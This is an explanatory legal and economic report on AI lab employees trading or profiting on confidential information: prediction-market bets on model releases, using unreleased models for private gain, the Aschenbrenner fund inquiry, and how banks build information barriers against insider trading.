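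The Second Circuit overturned the convictions in July 2025. It held that the scheme must target property, and that confidential business information qualifies only if it has commercial value to the victim, as Benesch's *Second Circuit Widens the Gap Between Wire Fraud and Intangible Interests* (2025) explains. OpenSea did not sell its homepage choices, whereas the *Journal* sold its columns to readers. The information's value to Chastain could not decide the question, because confidential information is always valuable to someone who can profit by betting on it.

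A release date could fall on either side of this line. A rival that knew the date could launch its own model a day earlier and draw customers' attention away, so secrecy may protect the lab's sales. But the lab doesn't sell the date and plans to make it public within weeks. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if launch partners paid for early notice or promised something valuable in return, or if the lab had lost sales after an earlier leak.

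A single benchmark score that the lab is about to publish is less likely to count as property, though it could still have commercial value if the lab were using it privately to win a large customer or raise money. Detailed results showing which training methods worked are much more likely to qualify, because they cost a lot to produce and would save a competitor the same expense. However, an employee betting on a leaderboard contract will usually need only the score, which may be the hardest kind of information to treat as property.

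Prosecutors appear to have anticipated this problem in Spagnuolo's case. They allege that Google's search rankings were commercially valuable and that the company strictly controlled access to them. A ruling on his motion to dismiss could therefore be the best early guide for labs. A similar problem arises in Van Dyke's case, where Akin Gump thinks the classified government information may not count as property because it has no commercial value.

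*Chastain* does not limit Rule 180.1, which depends on deception, not property. Prosecutors can therefore avoid the property question by charging commodities fraud if a bet is a swap. An employee who bets on a launch date may have committed no federal crime if the bet isn't a swap and the secret isn't property, although the lab can still dismiss her.

### Betting against bitcoin

Suppose a researcher's team uses an unreleased model to find a weakness in the cryptography that protects bitcoin. Before anyone announces the weakness, she borrows $10,000 worth of bitcoin and sells it at $59,000 a coin. If the price falls to $51,000, roughly as it did after the encryption warning of December 2026, she makes about $1,360. If she instead used $10,000 as a 20% deposit on bitcoin futures, she could bet $50,000 on the same fall and earn about $6,800, though a 20% rise in the price would wipe out her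 deposit.

The CFTC treats bitcoin as a commodity, and federal courts have agreed. Rule 180.1 covers fraud in ordinary sales of a commodity as well as in futures and swaps, so she cannot escape it by avoiding futures. The weakness is nonpublic and almost certainly material, and she is secretly using her employer's information for her own benefit. This looks like a stronger commodities case than a bet on a model release, because it doesn't depend on whether the trade was a swap.

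Wire fraud would be harder to prove. If the lab planned to report the weakness to the government rather than sell it, her lawyers could cite *Chastain* and argue that the secret had no commercial value to the lab. Prosecutors might reply that the lab could have used the discovery to sell security services. Which law applies also depends on how she places the bet, as the table shows.

| How she bets | Main US law | Likely dispute |
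|---|---|---|
| Sells borrowed bitcoin | Rule 180.1 | Whether her use of the secret deceived the lab |
| Sells bitcoin futures | Rule 180.1 | Much the same |
| Buys an event contract on a fall in bitcoin's price | Rule 180.1, if the contract is a swap | Whether it is a swap, though a price is plainly financial |
| Buys put options on a listed bitcoin fund | Rule 10b-5 | Whether she owed the lab a duty covering other companies' securities |
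| Shorts shares in a cryptocurrency exchange | Rule 10b-5 | The same, and whether the secret was material to the exchange |

Other people who knew of the weakness would face different legal limits. An NSA official who sold bitcoin futures could break the Eddie Murphy rule. That rule does not cover an ordinary sale of bitcoin, but Rule 180.1 might. An employee of a security company that a lab had briefed would owe whatever duty came with the briefing. An independent mathematician who found the same weakness with public tools would owe nobody a duty and could probably bet against bitcoin legally in the US, as long as she didn't mislead anyone about it.

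Insider dealing under European law again does not require a breach of duty. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation bans insider dealing in cryptocurrencies that trade on EU platforms. A researcher in Paris who used inside information to short bitcoin could therefore break the law even if her lab had approved the trade.

### The case for letting insiders bet

The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that insider trading moves share prices towards what a company is worth. He also thought trading profits were a good way to reward the people who create a company's value. The economist Robin Hanson has made the related argument that prediction markets exist to collect information, so banning the people who know the most makes them less useful.

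This argument has some force for AI because labs disclose so little about their internal models. Suppose a contract paid out if a lab reported by June that one of its models could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. If staff could bet on it, then months before the lab published anything, the price might climb from 10 cents to 80 cents. Officials would get a warning without anyone leaking a document. They might also trust it more than an anonymous rumour, because people who bet on false information lose money.

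Allowing the bets might also make them more informative. An employee who fears prosecution has reason to trade late, in small amounts and through several accounts. If she could trade openly, other traders might learn from her bets.

### The costs of letting insiders bet

Every dollar that an insider wins on an event contract comes from traders on the other side. Van Dyke's lawyers argued that he defrauded nobody, and one of them asked, "Who does he pay restitution to?" The traders who lost money to him may be hard to identify.

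Traders who suspect that insiders are present will demand better prices. Suppose a contract is worth 30 cents on public information, but one buyer in ten knows that the event is certain. A seller who cannot tell the buyers apart has to charge

0.10 × $1 + 0.90 × $0.30 = $0.37

to break even. The other nine buyers each pay 7 cents too much. If enough of them leave, the insider has nobody to trade with and the price stops being informative. Hanson has proposed a partial answer, in which a sponsor always offers to trade and accepts a limited loss. For a yes-or-no contract that starts at 50 cents, the most the sponsor can lose is *b* × ln 2, where *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. With *b* at $10,000, that is about $6,900. This protects ordinary traders from some of the cost, but someone has to be willing to pay it.

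The public may also learn less than Manne's argument suggests. Van Dyke allegedly traded for a week before the raid, and prosecutors say the markets gave the events low odds at the time. His bets were apparently too small to reveal much, although he might have bet more if it had been legal. A price also gives a probability but not the reason for it, so officials who saw the cyberattack contract reach 80 cents would not know which systems were at risk.

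Insider bets can reveal confidential information to competitors and adversaries. Competitors can use a release contract trading at 95 cents to time their own launches. A contract on a weakness in a particular encryption method could show attackers where to look before anyone had fixed the flaw. If the Maduro contracts had jumped to 90 cents in the last days of December, Venezuelan forces might have prepared for the raid.

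The bets can also change how staff do their jobs. If the employee with 33,333 contracts on a Friday release were a safety tester who found a serious flaw on Thursday, reporting it could delay the launch and cost her a $33,333 payout. A colleague who had bet on "no" would have a reason to invent a problem. Staff who own shares in the lab face similar temptations, but one person can rarely move the share price much, whereas a single tester may be able to decide whether a model ships by Sunday. Staff might also withhold useful findings from colleagues until they had placed their own bets.

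These harms are hardest to justify for release dates, since the public will learn the date within days or weeks. The case for insider betting is stronger for dangers that a lab might hide for months, but leaks about those dangers could also do the most damage, and they are what staff most need to report honestly. A lab could get some of the benefit by letting staff forecast such events for small prizes, as Google has done with internal prediction markets, and sharing the results privately with officials.

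## Using an unreleased model for private gain

An employee who bets on a launch date exploits a fact the lab has kept secret. Staff can also benefit from running the model, even when they have no confidential information about the problem they give it. They might use it to pick shares, find flaws in products, win a prize, build a side business or help a friend's investment fund. No US or European authority appears to have brought a case against a lab employee for using an unreleased model in these ways. Manabat adds that no US statute or SEC rule on insider trading deals specifically with AI, so the closest guidance comes from older cases about other kinds of misuse.

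Access to a model can stay valuable for a long time if the lab never releases it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think some internal models may be too dangerous to release.

### Picking shares from public accounts

Consider again the engineer who runs an unreleased model over published company accounts and buys the shares it ranks highest. If the ranking is good, he gains at the expense of the people who sell to him too cheaply, and the lab pays for the computing. He could defend himself with a short argument:

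1. Anyone may trade on a superior analysis of public data.
2. An unreleased model is a means of superior analysis.
3. He may therefore trade on what the model produces.

US law largely supports the claim about superior analysis. A forecast doesn't become illegal just because nobody else could have made it. In *Dirks*, the Supreme Court said that healthy markets need analysts who "ferret out and analyze information". In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980), the Second Circuit accepted the mosaic theory, which lets skilled analysts piece together fragments of information even if the result reveals something important that the company has not announced. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, research based on public data is also not in itself inside information, except for some research that the market expects to be published.

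The engineer loses this protection if the model draws on material information in the lab's own documents, such as an unannounced order with a small chipmaker. He might also lose it because of something confidential he knows himself. If he notices that the model can do most of what a software company's product does, then shorts the company after the model criticises its accounts, he will struggle to show that he relied on the accounts alone.

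The claim about the model is weaker, because a person owns his skill but not his employer's model. A hedge fund that buys satellite photographs of car parks to estimate shops' sales has paid for its advantage, whereas the engineer has his advantage because the lab trusted him with the model for work. Using the model this way doesn't make the trade securities fraud, any more than researching shares on an office computer would. For a misappropriation claim, the SEC would have to show that the ranking was the lab's confidential information and that he deceived the lab by using it.

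### Whether the ranking belongs to the lab

*Carpenter* offers the best support for the SEC because Winans's unpublished column counted as the *Wall Street Journal*'s property, even though the trial court found that it contained no inside information from the companies he wrote about. A ranking built entirely from public accounts could likewise belong to the lab, especially if the engineer's contract gives the lab everything he produces with its systems.

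But the *Journal* paid Winans to write the column and planned to publish it, and publication could move share prices. The lab never asked for a ranking of shares and may not know that one exists. Prosecutors charging wire fraud in New York would also have to show under *Chastain* that the ranking had commercial value to the lab, which they might be able to do if the lab sold investment tools to banks.

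The ranking may not be material either. Investors ignore most strangers' stock picks, and they would care about these only if they knew how well the model's earlier picks had done. Suppose the lab's private tests show that the model's top picks beat the market by 2% over the following month. Those results are clearly confidential, and an engineer who trusts the ranking because he has seen the results is using them too. The SEC would probably have a stronger case based on the test results than on the ranking.

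### Whether unauthorised use deceives the lab

Under *O'Hagan*, an employee deceives his employer if he secretly trades on information it entrusted to him. But the Supreme Court said the misappropriation theory does not cover someone who embezzles cash and buys shares with it, because cash has many uses and the fraud is complete before he buys anything. The engineer could argue that access to a model is like cash, since he could also have used it to write a novel. The SEC could reply that he misused the ranking rather than the access, and that the ranking has little use except for trading.

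A hacking case suggests another route. In October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, who lived in Ukraine, opened an online trading account with $42,500. On 17 October a hacker, who the SEC alleged was Dorozhko, broke into a server and downloaded IMS Health's unpublished results. Dorozhko began buying put options on IMS 37 minutes later and spent almost everything in the account. The company announced disappointing earnings that afternoon, its shares fell about 28% the next morning, and he sold within six minutes of the market's opening for a net profit of $286,456.59.

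Dorozhko owed no duty to IMS or to the company that ran the server, so a trial judge refused to freeze the money. The Second Circuit set that decision aside in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). It held that silence is fraudulent only if a person has a duty to speak, but that a lie can be fraudulent without one. It said that pretending to be someone else to get information is "plainly deceptive", whereas exploiting a weakness in computer code might be "mere theft". It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider how the hacker had got in.

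Applied to the engineer, this makes the way he obtained the ranking important.

| How he gets the ranking | Is he likely to have deceived the lab? |
|---|---|
| He writes "safety testing" on an access request but plans to trade | Yes, because he lied to get access |
| He has access for work and says nothing about his trades | Probably, if the ranking is the lab's confidential information |
| He exploits a flaw in the lab's access controls | Unclear, though his duty as an employee may matter even if the hacking was only theft |
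| The lab lets staff use the model for their own investments | Probably not |
| He tells the lab beforehand that he will trade on the ranking | No, under *O'Hagan* |

*Dorozhko* is an imperfect match even for the engineer who lies. The hacker took secret information about IMS that already existed, while the engineer would lie to get a tool and then use it to make something. The Second Circuit also acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had read the Supreme Court's cases as requiring a breach of duty.

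The engineer's argument is therefore sound if every input is public, the lab permits private use and he relies on no secret test results. If he breaks a rule on private use but tells no lies, the lab can dismiss him, though a fraud case would be uncertain. European law is usually stricter on insiders but may be more lenient here, because the test is whether the ranking is inside information, and breaking the lab's rules doesn't turn research on public data into inside information.

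### Finding flaws in other companies' products

Suppose an employee uses the model to find a serious flaw in a listed company's software. Many companies pay bounties for private reports of such flaws. The company and its customers benefit if it fixes the flaw, but the lab loses computing time and perhaps a discovery it wanted to handle itself. The employee could instead short the company's shares, publicise the flaw and profit from the resulting alarm, even if customers had no fix yet.

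MedSec, a security company, did something similar in 2016. It looked for flaws in pacemakers and other heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, and took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling. According to LegalReader, MedSec arranged to share in the profits from shorting St. Jude's shares. The two companies published their report on 25 August, and the shares fell by as much as 10% that day (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). According to the same article, University of Michigan researchers said the report had not proved that the flaws existed.

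St. Jude sued the two companies on 7 September, accusing them of deliberately spreading false information to lower its value, according to Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016). The Register's *St Jude sues short-selling MedSec over pacemaker 'hack' report* (2016) lists claims of false advertising, false statements, conspiracy and market manipulation, but not insider trading. MedSec had done its own research and owed St. Jude no duty, so it could trade on what it found as long as it told the truth.

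Later evidence mostly favoured the short sellers. A partner at Bishop Fox, a security firm whose report the defendants cited, called their statements "by and large, accurate", according to Lincoln Daily News. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who joined an independent team that tested the claims, noted in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later issued a recall for many of the devices. The FDA also sent a warning letter to Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, according to MPO. This evidence does not settle whether MedSec should have told the manufacturer first. St. Jude complained that the publicity frightened patients, who could hardly stop using their pacemakers while waiting for a fix.

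A lab employee who copied MedSec would be in a much weaker legal position. MedSec had the right to sell its findings, but hers would probably belong to the lab if she made them with its model. A flaw is also easier to treat as confidential information than a ranking of shares, because it is a fact about a product and not an opinion. If the flaw would matter to the maker's investors and she secretly shorts the maker's shares, the case looks like ordinary misappropriation. If she claims the bounty instead, no securities are involved, but she may be selling the lab's information, and she would commit fraud if she falsely told the bounty programme that she had the right to submit it.

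Whether an employee breaks computer misuse law depends on which computer she enters and how. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, because he was entitled to use the database, although not for that purpose. So an employee with proper access to a model probably doesn't break the Act by using the model for private gain. She may break it if she borrows a colleague's login to reach a model that is closed to her, or tests a security flaw on another company's live systems without permission.

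### Claiming a prize

Some prizes reward a discovery, and others reward beating other entrants. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. If an employee solved one with an unreleased model, the public would gain a proof, but the lab might lose the credit, and mathematicians without the model might lose a prize they were close to winning. If the employee used the model to win a forecasting or programming contest, the public would gain little, and the prize money would otherwise have gone to another entrant.

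Whether an employee may use an unreleased model in a prize contest depends mostly on the contest's rules. Kaggle, which runs data-science competitions, generally requires that outside tools be reasonably accessible to all entrants, and an unreleased model is not. If the employee uses one, certifies that she followed such a rule, and wins, she has obtained the prize by lying. Prosecutors would find wire fraud easier to argue here than in a case about a leaked launch date, because prize money is clearly property.

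If a contest's rules allow any tool and a lab employee names the model she used, she does not deceive the organizers. Her employment contract may still give the lab a claim to the winnings. Naming the model could also reveal one of its confidential abilities, so she may need the lab's permission to enter honestly.

### Building a side business

Suppose a lab engineer writes software for private clients in the evenings. Each job pays $5,000 and normally takes her 40 hours. Working 20 hours a week, she could finish three jobs in six weeks and earn $15,000. If the unreleased model makes her four times as fast, she can finish 12 and earn $60,000. The extra $45,000 overstates her advantage from early access, since a public model would also have made her faster. Competing freelancers lose work. Her clients may get their software sooner, but they face a risk if she has put their data into an experimental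 system.

Employment contracts usually decide who owns what staff create. California law lets staff keep inventions they make entirely on their own time without the employer's equipment, facilities or trade secrets, unless the invention relates to the employer's business or planned research. An engineer who builds a product with the lab's model has used the lab's equipment, so working at weekends is unlikely to protect her.

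Trade secret law applies if an employee uses or reveals information that has economic value because it is secret and that the lab has taken reasonable steps to protect. If the employee uses the model to write software for a client, the software might reveal nothing about the model. A product is more likely to exploit a trade secret if it is designed around an ability that the lab has not announced and is launched to coincide with the model's release.

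Senior staff also have a duty not to take their employer's business opportunities. Charles Guth was president of Loft, an American company that made sweets and ran soda fountains. He acquired a large stake in Pepsi-Cola for himself and built up the business with Loft's money, facilities and staff. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an order that gave the Pepsi shares to Loft. Under that decision, an executive may not take an opportunity if the company can afford it, it is in the company's line of business, the company has an interest in it, and taking it would put the executive's interests in conflict with the company's.

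A lab executive could face the same remedy if he discovers that the model can design a valuable drug and then founds a company to sell the drug. Arguing that the lab had no plans to enter the drug business is a weak defense if the lab sells a general-purpose model and is looking for new uses for it. The defense is weaker still in the UK, where a director can be liable for exploiting a company's opportunity even if the company could not have taken it.

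Junior staff have more freedom, although they still owe loyalty while employed. An engineer may generally prepare to start a rival business before she resigns, but she may not use the lab's model to build it.

### Advising a friend's fund

An employee's friend who runs a large fund can make far more from an unreleased model than the employee can alone. If the model's picks beat the market by 2% in a month, an employee who invests $10,000 earns about $200 more than the market return, while a fund that invests $100 million earns about $2 million more. The fund's investors gain at the expense of the people who trade with it. In return for access, the employee may receive a fee, a share of the profits or the promise of a job.

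An employee who consults for an investment fund can usually explain how language models work or why a published benchmark is misleading without tipping anyone, though her contract may forbid paid outside work. Telling the fund that the next model will launch on Friday is tipping if she expects a benefit and the information is material. Consultants have been prosecuted for sharing this kind of information. Walter Shimoon, who worked for the electronics manufacturer Flextronics, pleaded guilty in 2011 after giving hedge funds secrets, including details of unreleased Apple products.

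Running the model for the fund raises the same questions as the engineer's ranking, but involves more people. Skadden explains that in the Second Circuit a tipper must understand that disclosing the information would violate a confidence, but need not know which kind of legal breach she is committing. An employee who copies the model's answers into a message to a friend could meet that test if the lab had told staff that the answers were confidential. Skadden also warns that a firm may face regulatory risk if its staff deploy a model and deliberately avoid learning that it can use inside information in breach of a duty. A fund that asks a lab employee for the new model's answers would have difficulty claiming that it did not suspect a breach.

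### What people take with them when they leave

Staff normally owe a duty of confidentiality even after they leave a lab, so trading on a secret they remember can be misappropriation. They may otherwise use their general skills and experience, and California, where many lab staff work, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

Confidential facts lose their value at different speeds. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on working inside AI companies, reports that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Someone who left the company just after that stage could have known something important about the model until its release. The essay also reports that some staff moderately changed their views on the risks of AI after seeing how their company trained its models, while others found that the private information made little difference.

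| What a former employee remembers | When it stops being useful | May she invest on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The next model's launch date | When the lab announces it | Not while it is secret and material |
| A large unannounced order for chips | When the supplier or the lab reveals it | Not while it is secret and material |
| A costly training method that failed | Perhaps years later, when others have tried it | Risky, since it may be a trade secret |
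| How to judge whether a test score means much | It may stay useful throughout her career | Yes |

In practice, confidential knowledge is harder to separate from public knowledge. An engineer's belief that models will keep improving may rest partly on published results and partly on an unpublished test she saw in her last week at the lab. As labs publish more over the following months, her belief depends less on that test, and a prosecutor would find it harder to connect the test to any particular trade.

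### Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund

The best-known former lab employee to become an investor is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined an OpenAI safety team in 2023. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said that he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI, and that the company really dismissed him over a memo criticising its security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

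Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting rapid progress in AI, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. The fund bought shares in businesses likely to benefit from AI, such as chipmakers and power companies, and bet against industries likely to fall behind. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion.

The fund now manages more than $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which was written before Anthropic's shares began trading. The same article says the fund managed more than $20 billion before the summer, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* puts its peak at $45 billion. In July 2026, AI shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most or all of its publicly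 traded shares to the investment firm Citadel.

Its returns give little evidence of secret information. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Those figures imply that investors' money had grown more than fivefold in the first half:

1.885 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 5.4

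Large bets with borrowed money on rising AI shares can produce both a gain and a loss on that scale.

The public evidence about Aschenbrenner's reasoning points mostly to general expertise. An AI governance expert told Goldman that his essay packaged what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". That view still gave him an advantage over investors who didn't share it, but anyone could read it in his essay. When AI shares fell in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, his fund bought. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, said Aschenbrenner and his research director had already been following DeepSeek. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI nine months earlier, and its secrets would have helped him only a little in judging a Chinese rival's published model.

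Outsiders can't rule out that he also remembered useful confidential facts, particularly in the fund's first months. US funds' public filings list many of their quarter-end holdings but omit short sales and the reasons for purchases. He also has a personal connection to a lab. Goldman reported that he was engaged to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) covered the wedding. Spouses normally owe each other a duty not to trade on confidences. There is no public evidence that she has passed him any of Anthropic's secrets.

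*SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the SEC subpoenaed banks for information about the fund's trading. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) names the banks as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The fund said it expected regulators to examine any prominent fund with such large gains or losses, and that it would cooperate. Such an inquiry can end without action, and the SEC has not publicly accused Aschenbrenner or the fund of insider trading.

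## How banks separate confidential information from trading

One department of a large bank may help a company prepare for a sale while another trades the company's shares or recommends them to customers. The first department has to keep the sale secret, and the second could profit from knowing about it. Since the late 1960s, banks and brokers have managed this conflict with information barriers, long called Chinese walls, which are rules, separations and checks that keep confidential information from people who could trade on it. AI labs could copy parts of these barriers, but a lab's secrets are harder to confine than a bank's.

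### Why one firm's duties conflict

A securities firm may not trade on its corporate clients' secrets or pass them on ("tipping"). But *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) explains that a broker who recommends a share implies that he has an adequate basis for doing so, and should disclose any bad news he knows. Suppose a firm's underwriters, who help companies sell new securities, learn that a client is about to report a loss while the firm's brokers are recommending the client's shares. The brokers would be tipping if they warned their customers, but if they said nothing, they would be giving advice that the firm has reason to think is wrong.

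An information barrier addresses this by keeping confidential information from brokers, so they can honestly base their advice on public information. It does little for customers, who may still buy shares that someone else in the firm knows are overpriced. In the 1970s, customers sued the brokerage firm Shearson Hammill for recommending shares in Tidal Marine when its corporate finance department allegedly knew that the company was short of cash. The trial judge held that a firm in that position must stop recommending the shares. He later acknowledged that his ruling could make it very hard for one firm to run both brokerage and corporate finance. The appeals court sent the case back for more fact-finding, and the parties settled before the question was resolved.

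Varn thinks a barrier should generally protect a firm from such claims, but not when the firm trades for its own account, because its interests are then directly opposed to those of the investors it trades with.

### The Douglas Aircraft leak

Merrill Lynch was preparing to sell bonds for Douglas Aircraft when, on 20 June 1966, Douglas told a Merrill vice-president that its profits had collapsed. Douglas had estimated earnings of at least $4 a share for the year, but now expected roughly to break even. The news reached Merrill's aerospace analyst, Arch Catapano, the next day. According to Calvello's *A Crime Foretold*, he had agreed to discuss it with only two named colleagues and nobody outside the firm. He passed it to sales staff anyway, and five employees soon told investment funds.

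One fund ordered the sale of all its Douglas shares within 15 minutes of hearing the news. The SEC's *In the Matters of Investors Management Co., Inc. et al* (1971) covers a group of these clients, who sold 133,400 shares over three days and sold another 21,100 short, for more than $13.3 million in total. Douglas announced the bad news on 24 June, and by the next trading day its share price had fallen from about $90 to $69. The same shares were then worth about $10.7 million, so the clients were about $2.6 million better off than if they had waited. The SEC (1968) found that Merrill had meanwhile kept buying Douglas shares for other customers who knew nothing about the losses.

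Merrill shared inside information with clients to win business. Dolgopolov explains in *Insider Trading, Chinese Walls, and Brokerage Commissions* that the New York Stock Exchange fixed commissions at the time, so brokers could not attract large customers by charging less, but they could offer inside information. In return, clients traded through Merrill or told other brokers to give it part of their commissions. One fund had $3,000 credited to the salesman who had tipped it.

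Merrill settled in November 1968 without admitting the allegations. The SEC suspended two of Merrill's offices, for 21 and 15 days, and seven people were suspended without pay for 21 to 60 days. Merrill also adopted a written policy that Dolgopolov calls the first formal barrier to emerge under pressure from regulators, although some firms already had informal ones. The policy let underwriters share a client's material secrets only with senior executives, the legal department, researchers whose views they needed, and outsiders working on the same sale of securities. Anyone who received a secret had to observe the same limits.

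The SEC declined to say in advance that the policy would be adequate. Its caution was justified, because underwriters could still tell research analysts, and the policy relied on those analysts to keep their promise of confidentiality. The Douglas news had leaked through an analyst, Catapano, who broke that kind of promise.

### The 1988 law

In 1988, after a series of Wall Street scandals, Congress passed the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act, which made such controls compulsory for brokers, dealers and investment advisers. The requirements are now in section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act for brokers and dealers, and section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act for advisers. Firms must establish, maintain and enforce written policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, taking into account the nature of their business, so a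 firm that has a good policy but doesn't enforce it is breaking the law.

Skadden notes that a firm can violate these sections even if nobody trades on the information. A firm's controls must be reasonable, not perfect, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what similar firms do. Good controls could protect a firm even before 1988. In 1970, an executive of the restaurant chain Lum's told a Lehman Brothers salesman about a lower earnings forecast. The salesman told an investment adviser, which sold its clients' entire holding in Lum's. According to Dolgopolov, Lehman escaped liability because it had a well-staffed compliance department.

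An AI lab is not a broker or an investment adviser, so neither section normally applies to it. But the 1988 Act also lets the SEC seek penalties from other employers if they knew, or recklessly ignored, that an employee was likely to trade illegally but took no appropriate steps to prevent it.

### How the parts work together

Suppose a bank agrees to advise a software company on a possible sale. Its investment bankers work on the "private side", with the other staff who routinely receive confidential information, and its traders and brokers work on the "public side". The two sides usually have separate offices and computer folders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2024) describes one bank's version of the procedures that follow.

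The lead banker first reports the deal to the control room, a compliance team that tracks the bank's confidential projects. The banker also lists the people who need to know about the deal, and only they can open its files. When adding a colleague later, the banker records the colleague's name, the date and the reason.

The control room then puts the software company on a watch list, which it keeps secret from the traders. The traders can keep buying and selling the company's shares because they know nothing about the sale. The control room reviews trades in those shares by the bank, its employees and people connected to them. For example, a large purchase of call options by a banker's brother the day after the first meeting should prompt questions.

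A restricted list is stricter and more visible. When a company goes on it, the bank stops recommending the company's shares and trading them for its own account, and usually stops staff from trading them too. The control room may wait until the deal is public before listing the company, because anyone who saw a sudden ban would suspect that something was about to happen.

If the bankers need a trader's opinion on how investors would react to a certain price, they have to bring the trader "over the wall". The control room approves the request, warns the trader that the information is confidential, and records the time. From then on, the trader may not deal in the shares or related securities, encourage others to do so, or pass on the information. The restriction ends when the information is public or no longer material. The bank loses some of the trader's normal work in the meantime, so it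 has a reason to bring over as few people as possible.

Banks also use this procedure with outsiders. Morgan Stanley's policy required staff to ask investors whether they wanted to receive possibly material information before disclosing any. Investors could refuse and remain free to trade.

The written records let the bank work out later who knew what and when. If a trader bought the shares on Monday and was brought over the wall on Wednesday, the log supports his claim that he did not know about the deal on Monday. If the bankers had told him informally before Monday, the log will be wrong, and the control room will not know to question the purchase.

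### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas, a US broker, executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. It told customers that it kept the two businesses separate. The SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 almost anyone at the firm could open a database of customers' completed trades, using two widely shared logins. The database included customers' names and what they had bought or sold. A trader who saw that a large fund had been buying a stock all day could guess that the fund would buy more the next day, and buy the stock before the fund did.

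Virtu noticed the problem in August 2018 but did not fix it until April 2019, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025). The company has said it reported the matter to the SEC voluntarily and that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database, according to a Reuters report carried by KELO-FM.

The SEC did not find that anyone at Virtu had traded improperly, but this is weak evidence that nobody did. According to Investment Executive, the SEC also alleged that Virtu had not tracked who opened the data and so could not tell whether its traders had used it. With shared passwords, even a complete log would not have shown who had logged in.

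A federal court in New York entered the settlement on 2 December 2025. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and to a permanent order against violating section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including that Virtu had misled its customers. The case shows that a firm can pay a penalty for weak controls without proof of insider trading, although no court ruled on the facts.

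### Morgan Stanley's block trades

Pawan Passi ran the Morgan Stanley desk that bought large blocks of shares from big investors and resold them. Sellers wanted secrecy because the share price could fall if others learned that a block was coming. From June 2018 to August 2021, Passi and a subordinate told selected funds about upcoming sales. The funds sold the shares short, expecting to buy replacements from Morgan Stanley's block. This gave the bank ready buyers, so it was less likely to be left with unsold shares.

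At 1:35 pm on 19 March 2019, a large shareholder in Invitation Homes emailed Passi about a possible sale and thanked him for keeping it confidential. Within the same minute, Passi phoned a hedge fund manager. Between 2:10 pm and just after the market closed, the fund bet about $22.2 million against the shares. Morgan Stanley bought 43 million shares that afternoon at $23.22 each and sold 2.5 million of them to the fund. The bank made about $3.4 million on the block, or 8 cents a share.

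Those tips went to outsiders, but Morgan Stanley's internal barrier was also failing. Passi's desk, on the private side, often asked public-side traders to help price blocks. It formally brought them over the wall for sales registered with the SEC, but usually not for unregistered ones, so the traders consulted on unregistered sales could still trade the shares. The bank's rules also did not require it to put those shares on the watch list. The public-side division sold some of the same shares short while Passi's desk was negotiating to buy them.

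The bank's monitoring system flagged one of these short positions, which the traders had built up on 16 and 17 February 2021. Almost a year later, a reviewer concluded that misuse was impossible because the block sale had taken place after the market closed on the 17th. That reasoning was wrong, because the desk had been negotiating the sale while the traders were building the position. The SEC found that the bank had failed to check properly for misuse, but did not conclude that the traders had used the confidential information.

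Morgan Stanley settled in January 2024 for about $249 million: $138.3 million in profits, $28.1 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Payments in a parallel criminal settlement counted towards part of that total. Passi paid a $250,000 penalty and accepted restrictions on working in the industry, according to the SEC (2024). Virtu's $2.5 million is a better guide to what a weak internal barrier costs a firm, because most of Morgan Stanley's total related to profits from the leaks to funds.

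### Where barriers tend to fail

Passi leaked his desk's secrets even though, as its head, he was responsible for keeping them. Senior managers who supervise both sides of a bank, and so sit "above the wall", create another problem. Merrill's 1968 policy allowed senior executives to receive underwriting secrets. An executive who knows about a deal can influence the public side without revealing anything, for instance by suggesting that traders reduce a position. Someone outside the executive's chain of command needs to review such instructions, as well as the executive's own trades.

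Watch lists are often late because the control room relies on bankers to report their deals. If talks begin on Monday and the banker reports them on Thursday, nobody checks trades against the deal for three days. The control room can reduce the damage by recording when the talks began and reviewing trades made since then.

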